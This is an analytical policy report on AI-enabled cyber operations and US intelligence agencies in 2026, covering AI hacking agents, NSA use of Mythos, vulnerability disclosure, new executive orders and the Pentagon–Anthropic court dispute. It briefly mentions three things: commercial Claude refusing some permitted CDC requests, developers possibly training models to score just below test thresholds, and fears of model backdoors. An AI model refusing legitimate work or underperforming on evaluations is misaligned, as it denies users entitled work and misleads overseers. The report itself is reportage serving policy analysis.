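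Kaspersky, another security firm, investigated a smaller campaign in which Chinese-speaking intruders used a similar program, CyberStrikeAI, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, explored for a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the network's administrator accounts.

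CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that these frameworks use the same techniques against the same flaws as earlier attacks, but let intruders try more victims and more routes, faster. The FBI has seen intruders using ARTEX go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

ARTEX is also noisy, making so many attempts that it sets off alarms, though defenders may struggle to respond in time. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said of such speed that "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth" (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). That trade-off may suit a group that wants a few successes from 200 attempts, but it would suit an agency much less if it needed to read one ministry's mail for years.

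The most serious reports concern the American government. On 4 December the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that Chinese-linked hackers using ARTEX were probably behind recent breaches at several agencies. The officials were quite confident that the hackers had breached an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The hackers also appear to have reached the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters story, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, with a headline that described the CIA and FBI systems as classified, but the story itself called them only sensitive. Reuters could not verify the Times report. Nobody has established publicly how much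 the hackers took.

CISA confirms that it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI attack programs, some at federal agencies. It would not tell reporters how many agencies were involved (Greig 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

### The NSA's reported use of Mythos

According to The CyberWire, Axios reported in April 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency tried the model on its own systems before testing it on Microsoft products.

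In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. It also reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, guiding the NSA's use of the model and adapting it to particular tasks.

The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the arrangement. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) pointed out that neither the NSA nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed it. Other outlets gave slightly different accounts. TechSpot cited one person as saying that Mythos would be useful for infiltrating foreign networks, while Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, cited two and gave China and Iran as examples. TechRepublic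 wrote that the NSA had begun "exploring" offensive use, which is a much weaker claim than that it was using the model in attacks. All of these articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so they do not make it more credible.

| Claim | Who supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies tested Mythos on classified government systems | Senator Warner by name, and an unnamed US official | How far the model got |
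| About six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA | Unnamed sources of the Financial Times | Whether they take part in live operations |
| The NSA uses Mythos for offensive work | Unnamed sources of the Financial Times | Whether this means preparation or actual attacks |
| Mythos has helped the NSA enter a foreign network | No public source | Everything |

The engineers' presence is weak evidence that AI is being used in live operations. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that contractors with security clearances have always worked beside the operators of offensive cyber programmes. An agency would want the same help to set up a model for finding flaws, sorting stolen documents or checking its own networks.

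The agencies are more open about their general plans. Rudd listed exploitation among the NSA's and Cyber Command's uses for AI, and the FBI has made adopting AI "to Scale Operations" an objective of its cyber strategy. So it is very plausible that the NSA wants Mythos for offensive work, and the Financial Times may well be right that the agency has started using it that way. The public has no evidence of how well the model performs in offensive work.

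### More flaws than repairs

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, from fewer than 700 a year earlier to around 1,400. These figures exclude undetected exploitation.

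Totals like these need careful reading because organisations count different things. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, but only three deserved an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*.

Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% had a recorded fix, though some of the others may have been reported recently, with repairs on the way.

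An AI model can search code for flaws continuously, but most steps in fixing one involve people. A maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, find its cause, change the code, check that the change breaks nothing else, and release a new version. Everyone who uses the software then has to install it. A hospital may wait months to install an update because it could stop a scanner from working.

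In May, the newsletter writer prof serious (2026) concluded in *The 'Mythos Moment'* that the constraint in cybersecurity was moving from finding flaws to fixing them. Suppose three volunteers maintain a program and can repair ten flaws a month. If AI raises the number of reports from eight a month to forty, their backlog grows by thirty a month, and a model that finds even more flaws would make it grow faster. AI can also write repairs, which should help, but people still have to check and install them.

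Slow patching helps attackers even when they discover nothing new. ARTEX mostly tries exploits for known flaws that system owners have not yet patched. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then target systems that have not been updated. AI speeds up this comparison. Because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, finding flaws helps defenders only as fast as they can patch them.

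### To disclose a flaw or keep it

When an intelligence agency tells a software maker about an unknown flaw, the agency's own country becomes safer, but so do its targets, who often run the same software. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can use it to spy on them, but another country may find it too, or someone may steal the exploit. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built an exploit for it, EternalBlue. After the exploit leaked, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

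The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It works as follows:

1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
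2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the other member agencies and asks which of them have an interest in the flaw.
3. Those agencies have five business days to accept or dispute the recommendation. If they dispute it, experts from the agencies involved have seven business days to reach agreement.
4. If the experts fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board meets monthly. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, among them the CIA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Commerce.
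5. An agency that disagrees with the board can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
6. If the answer is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days. If the answer is to withhold, the members reconsider it every year until the flaw becomes public.

Members weigh how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these against the intelligence they would gain and whether they could get it another way. The rules allow exceptions, such as when an agreement with a foreign government or private company restricts what the United States may disclose.

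The process was built to handle a small number of flaws. The government disclosed 39 through it in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had withheld in earlier years, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023* (2025). The government has not published how many it kept. Anthropic's ledger holds about 130 times as many flaws as the government disclosed that year. Many of them would be useless for spying, but an agency with Mythos and a large budget could still find far more than ten departments can discuss one by one.

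If the NSA submitted 400 flaws in a month and members disagreed about only a tenth of them, the board would have 40 disputes at its next meeting, which would take ten hours at 15 minutes each. It would also have to review every flaw the government keeps each year. The members could reduce the load by disclosing minor flaws automatically and discussing only the valuable ones, but somebody would first have to decide which are minor. If the NSA decided, the agency with the strongest interest in keeping flaws would have more control over what the other members see.

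AI also changes how long a software flaw is likely to stay secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. At that rate, about 75% would still be secret after five years. If many countries ran similar models over the same code and the rate rose to, for example, 30%, only about 17% would still be secret after five years. Nobody has measured the new rate, but if it has risen sharply, agencies have a stronger reason to disclose a flaw, or to use it quickly before somebody else finds it.

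The shortage of repairs, however, weakens the case for disclosure. Telling an overloaded maintainer about a flaw does little good if the repair takes a year, and in the meantime more people know about the flaw. An agency could use this as an argument for secrecy. The agency could also help write the repair, which would require money and staff time but make disclosure more useful.

### Operations that nobody reports

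AI companies can monitor only the use of their own models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that more skilled groups may choose open-source models or other suppliers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic already cannot monitor the many ARTEX users who rely on DeepSeek. The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic calls its 2026 cases the most notable it found and warns that they are not typical misuse.

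Security firms have a similar problem. CrowdStrike could describe Vapor Panda's methods because it recovered records of the operator's instructions to the agents. Investigators are much less likely to get such records from a group that quietly breaks into three networks than from one that attacks 200 in 11 days. The known cases may therefore make AI intrusions look noisier and clumsier than they usually are.

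They also don't reliably measure how much AI helped. Vapor Panda was spying before it adopted ARTEX, and its list of targets has since grown. CrowdStrike has not published an estimate of how many organisations the group would have entered in the same 11 days using its old methods.

Western companies have published detailed accounts of Chinese and Russian cyber operations that used AI, but none of American or British ones. These accounts are a poor guide to which countries use AI most, because agencies keep their operations secret, the targets of well-run espionage don't notice it, and American companies have commercial and legal reasons not to expose their own government's operations.

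## How agencies get access to frontier models

Private companies build the frontier models, so an intelligence agency needs the maker's cooperation to get one. In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview, and it had given the model to more than 40 companies and organisations. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the NSA was using it but that CISA, which defends civilian federal computers, did not have it. In May Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

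In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on testing new models before their release, and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on buying and using them.

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the tests and a voluntary scheme for developers. The Pentagon was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA.

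The tests are a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and this one measures cyber capabilities. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but the order gives no score or example to indicate where that threshold might lie. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

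The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. DiMolfetta takes it to mean that the director decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department helps to design the scheme, and its testing institute, CAISI, had done most of the government's published testing, but the director doesn't have to consult the department about the determination. The NSA therefore has a large say in which models count as sensitive while also wanting to use them. A lower threshold would make more unreleased models available to it.

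Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. For example, if a company plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could get access on 2 August, two months before the public. The company could also choose to give the government only a week of early access, or none.

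Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but the order does not set them. Depending on what the company and the government agree, an agency might only be able to measure a model's abilities, or it might be able to spend the month looking for flaws in foreign software.

The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, which would give officials a say in lists like Anthropic's. The order also tells CISA to help other agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The clearinghouse is a sensible response to the growing backlog of unfixed flaws, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides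 no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for it in its 2027 budget.

Section 3 of the order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. This applies only to that section, so the government kept its powers under other laws. Ten days later it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. A developer might volunteer its next model to stay on good terms with officials, or withhold it for fear of how they would use the results.

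### The August framework

A White House official said the scheme was ready by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House had still not published the scheme in September.

The White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, DiMolfetta reported. This could be a serious gap, because recent open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. If that lag persists, anyone will be able to download a model with capabilities like those of a covered model within months of the secret tests. The Congressional Research Service warns of other gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

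The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one for security tests. In a dispute, a company can cut off a customer of its online service, but it may have no technical means of stopping a copy on the government's own computers.

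Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model. His remarks are good evidence of what the agency wants, but they do not show that the voluntary programme is working.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work. In it, Trump blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and for relying too heavily on single suppliers.

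Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their national security staff "without delay". They had until 3 October to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers. The Pentagon had already reached agreements with eight AI companies in May to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Having several suppliers protects an agency if one fails. It also gives suppliers less power to set conditions, since the agency can turn to a competitor.

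The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it where necessary. Agencies must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

The accountability provisions forbid agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and make commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Kosiba promised that people at the NSA would "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI was legal. But the memorandum does not appoint anyone outside the agencies to check that they comply. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties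 group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Another clause requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year for work that national security requires, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

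It is unclear whether a company would break these policies by forbidding certain uses in its contract. The memorandum doesn't explicitly require suppliers to allow every lawful use. But officials could argue that a contractual ban is a way to "prevent use", even though it doesn't let the company switch anything off. A secret annex, due by 3 September, may settle the question for the agencies without the public learning the answer.

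### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By June, that question had been in court for three months. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use them for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account follows the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

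The Pentagon was content with Anthropic at first. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new platform, it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

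Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

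Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum supported the designation, wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

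Mythos made the government's position harder to maintain. In April the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos Preview in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Parts of the Pentagon besides the NSA were already using it, according to Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), though Reuters could not immediately verify this.

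### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The 2018 law allows a supplier to challenge its exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
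| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which Congress wrote after concerns it raised in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the measures | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that the designation violated Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

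The government's rationale rested entirely on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what officials ask it. The government offered no evidence against this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, but held that this did not justify the wider penalties.

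The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In September the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and makes contractors' position less certain.

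Both courts examined Michael's reasons, but they applied different laws and differed on how far judges should defer to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority in Washington held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The Washington ruling is therefore better evidence of how much freedom judges will give the Pentagon than of any danger in Claude. The California judgment is more informative about the technology, because Lin compared the specific claims with the evidence.

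On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

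Unless the court has acted since then, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law. Lin's judgment removed the legal basis for the much broader ban on dealings with Anthropic. After the judgment, Michael said that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

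### Whether a supplier may limit lawful use

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president, Congress and the courts should decide how the military may use AI, rather than Anthropic's unelected managers. If every supplier added its own rules, officers would also have to know which company's model they were using before they knew what they were allowed to do with it.

Another argument against letting suppliers set limits is that they could delay or block government work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer tracking a missile may not have time to make that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic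 did not object to that use. A supplier can also influence what a model will do through training. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners corrected the problem.

Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the buyer may then buy from another company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In May, the company's lawyer argued in court that officials could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

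Anthropic also knows how its models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. If an agency lawfully holds travel records, public posts and commercial data on millions of people, its analysts can closely study only a few hundred of them, but a model could profile every one. Each record might still be lawful to hold, but the result would be something legislators had never considered. Limiting the government to "lawful" conduct also leaves it considerable freedom when its own lawyers interpret the law in secret.

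The case for acting against a company that limits the use of its model depends largely on whether the government has a real alternative. The Pentagon has eight companies on its classified networks, so it loses little if one of them refuses two uses, and the case for punishing that company is weak. If only one company had a model that could protect the country's networks, its conditions would be much closer to a veto over policy, and the argument for compelling it would be stronger. The government would still have to explain why it needed those particular uses. In this dispute the limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

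### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

In June, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5 because the administration had placed it under export control, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The article relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

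The agency's red teams, which attack its own side's networks to find weaknesses, also lost access, according to a US official cited by The Economist's defence editor. Their authority to use Mythos depended on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access. Anthropic had by then expanded the programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

DiMolfetta reported that the administration later lifted the restrictions. He also cited a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work was lost to the interruption.

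NSPM-11 requires agencies to protect themselves against a company or an adversary that might disable their AI. It has no equivalent requirement to protect against disruption by another branch of the US government. Keeping a copy of the model on its own computers would make the NSA less exposed to a company's decisions, but it would still have to obey a government order to stop using the model. Having several suppliers would help in both cases, unless the order covered all of them.

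### Secret thresholds

The tests under Executive Order 14409 are hard to challenge because they are secret. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Without a definition, most members of Congress cannot judge whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or whether the voluntary scheme should become compulsory. Members of the intelligence committees can receive secret briefings, but they cannot discuss the details in public or show them to experts who lack clearance.

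The courts also have little basis to intervene, because the order creates no right that a company or citizen can enforce against the government. In the California case, Lin could reject the Pentagon's claims about hidden access because the government had to give its reasons and Anthropic could answer them. But if the NSA designated a model based on a secret test, a company might never see the evidence it needed to dispute the result.

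Outside researchers would want to repeat the tests, or at least check whether they measure what officials think they do. Officials can share results with them but are not required to. Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI in June for comparing Chinese and American models "in a public fashion". Private companies and foreign governments can use public comparisons in their decisions, and scientists can point out mistakes in them.

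The argument for secrecy is that published tests would help adversaries. If the tests include unknown flaws or copies of real military networks, publishing them would give attackers a guide. A list of covered models would show foreign spies which ones were most worth stealing. Developers could also train a model to do well on known tasks, or to score just below the threshold, which would make the results less reliable.

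These are strong reasons to hide the tasks themselves, but weaker reasons to hide which kinds of ability are tested and roughly what level triggers a designation. AISI already publishes how many steps its test networks have and how often models complete them, but not the solutions. If the threshold were, for example, a complete attack on a 32-step network in half of all attempts, a foreign agency would learn little from it beyond what AISI's reports already contain. The government could also let a few independent experts with clearance examine the tests and publish their conclusions.

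Secrecy creates its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models together in federal computer systems could attract attackers. This is a practical concern because systems at the FBI and elsewhere have reportedly been breached.

In early December, news reports alleged that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause research into breaking the encryption that protects online banking and private messages. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*) but did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Such a pause could protect ordinary users while engineers strengthen the encryption. It could also help the NSA keep a method of breaking codes to itself, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was behind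 the request.

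## How intelligence agencies have reorganised around AI

An agency that has obtained a frontier model still has to decide who runs it, which data it may read and who answers for its mistakes. In September 2026 the NSA began its biggest reorganisation in about ten years, with AI as one of five priorities. The CIA, Cyber Command and several allied services have also changed. The agencies announced some of these changes, but most details of the NSA's plan come from anonymous sources.

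### The NSA's five mission centres

Rudd told NSA staff about the plan in early September and gave them 30 days to start carrying it out. Matishak reported that five "mission centres", one each for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, would replace the existing directorates. Each would have its own chief, and Rudd had already chosen some, including the head of AI. A former official expected all five centres to be able to do everything required of them ("full operational capability") by January 2027.

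The Washington Post broke the story, and *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) relays more of its details. The new chiefs were to submit their plans by the end of September, and the centres were to start work in mid-October. Rudd was considering outsiders for the top jobs, and some staff disliked this. These details also come from unnamed current and former officials.

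AI may not be the main reason for the plan. Matishak's sources said it was meant to get intelligence to forces in the field faster. Rudd spent decades in special forces and told senators in January that his "first priority is speed". AI can help with that, but so can shorter chains of approval. The plan is therefore stronger evidence of Rudd's desire for a faster agency than of a need to restructure because of AI.

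The five subjects overlap. If analysts found that hackers working for Beijing were using AI agents against American power companies, the case would belong to the China, cybersecurity and AI centres at once, and somebody would have to decide which chief controls it. Officials expect Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks, to go under global intelligence. The chief of the China centre would then depend on a colleague's staff to get into the most important Chinese targets.

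When the plan became public, it was also unclear how the new centres would work with Cyber Command, which shares a campus and many resources with the NSA. The future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA exchanges information about hackers with private companies, was unclear too. The Record had reported earlier in the year that the NSA had chosen permanent heads for that centre and for its Cybersecurity Directorate, which had lacked one for about a year. The plan may have changed the organisations they were chosen to lead.

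DiMolfetta expected the work to begin in October, and a report that autumn described new hiring alongside the reorganisation, which suggests the reorganisation went ahead. Public sources up to early December do not show how many of the five centres had opened. The best-confirmed change, made over the summer before the plan, was that the NSA gave its hacking unit back the name TAO, which it had lost in 2016. An NSA spokesperson explained the decision on the record, according to The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*. The unit also has its own new building.

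Rudd and his deputy, Tim Kosiba, reportedly know that such a fast change will "break things". One former official told the Post that Rudd had admitted he did not know how the agency would do it, and that he planned to make quick decisions it could reverse if they proved wrong. That approach is reasonable for reporting lines and job titles, but it works less well for staff, because an experienced analyst who resigns after a change may not return if the agency reverses it.

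### NSA21 and EVO25

The NSA's previous large reorganisation, called NSA21, began in February 2016 under Admiral Michael Rogers. Until then, one directorate spied on foreign targets and another protected classified American networks. Rogers merged them into a Directorate of Operations, according to The Washington Post's *NSA plans major revamp, merging offensive and defensive wings*. Attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques, so Rogers expected them to learn from each other. The NSA planned to finish in two years, Fortune (2016) reported.

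Many current and former officials now consider NSA21 a failure that added to the bureaucratic confusion, according to Matishak's sources, and one told the Post that the wider effort remains unfinished ten years later. A former employee told The Record that before 2016 TAO had been moving the people who write hacking tools closer to the people who use them, and that NSA21 separated them. If a tool fails on one ministry's server, the operator needs the programmer to change it that night, and the request takes longer when it has to pass through two chains of command.

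The NSA set up the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, giving its defensive side an organisation of its own again after three years. Michigan Public (2019) reported that the directorate's first head, Anne Neuberger, was to bring together the agency's offensive and defensive abilities. The NSA thus gave much the same reason for creating this directorate as it had for merging two others earlier.

These judgements of NSA21 come mainly from anonymous people who lived through it, and some of them miss the old TAO. The agency has published no figures, such as how long it took to get into a new target before and after 2016. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the structure failed or staff simply disliked it.

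A second plan, EVO25, began around the start of Trump's second term and would have consolidated the NSA's offices. According to Matishak, many people saw it as a way to stop DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, from imposing its own plan. The agency eventually abandoned EVO25. Agencies sometimes reorganise to protect themselves from their own government, which is another reason not to assume that every new structure is a response to technology.

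Rudd has allowed about four months for a change similar to one that Rogers could not finish in two years. The new plan also partly reverses the old one by restoring TAO and giving cybersecurity its own centre.

### Staff losses

The NSA lost about 2,100 people, or 8% of its workforce, in 2025 as the administration cut the federal government, according to The Record's *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025) had given a similar figure, citing three unnamed people. Some accepted offers to resign early with continued pay, and others lost their jobs. The agency also had no confirmed director for nearly a year before Rudd arrived. Former officials warned at the time that the staff cuts and the vacancy could together damage morale and long-term cyber capabilities, according to Nextgov/FCW's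 *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025).

TAO lost only people in the "low dozens", according to a former official, but its staff are unusually hard to replace. Current and former hackers say that certification to run operations can take more than a year, and that recruits must also pass stricter security vetting than the NSA's usual top-secret checks. In August the NSA invited hundreds of former TAO staff to a reunion, where Kosiba was to ask them to come back. Many still have security clearances and work as contractors on the same campus.

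General Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA and Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, called Rudd's plan "probably necessary" at a conference on 6 October but said that its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He also worried about the age of the government's national security workforce. Half of it is over 50, only 10% is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately.

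Nakasone argues for change because intruders have become faster. Defenders used to aim to notice an intrusion within one minute, decide what to do within ten and act within sixty. He cited the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to the rest of the network, compared with hours in 2018. On average, a defender who took the full sixty minutes would act about half an hour after the intruder had spread. Nakasone knows the agency well, but he also sits on the board of OpenAI, which would benefit if the government bought more AI.

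The cuts may also make AI harder to adopt, because the experienced people who could check a model's output may have left.

### AI offices at the NSA and Cyber Command

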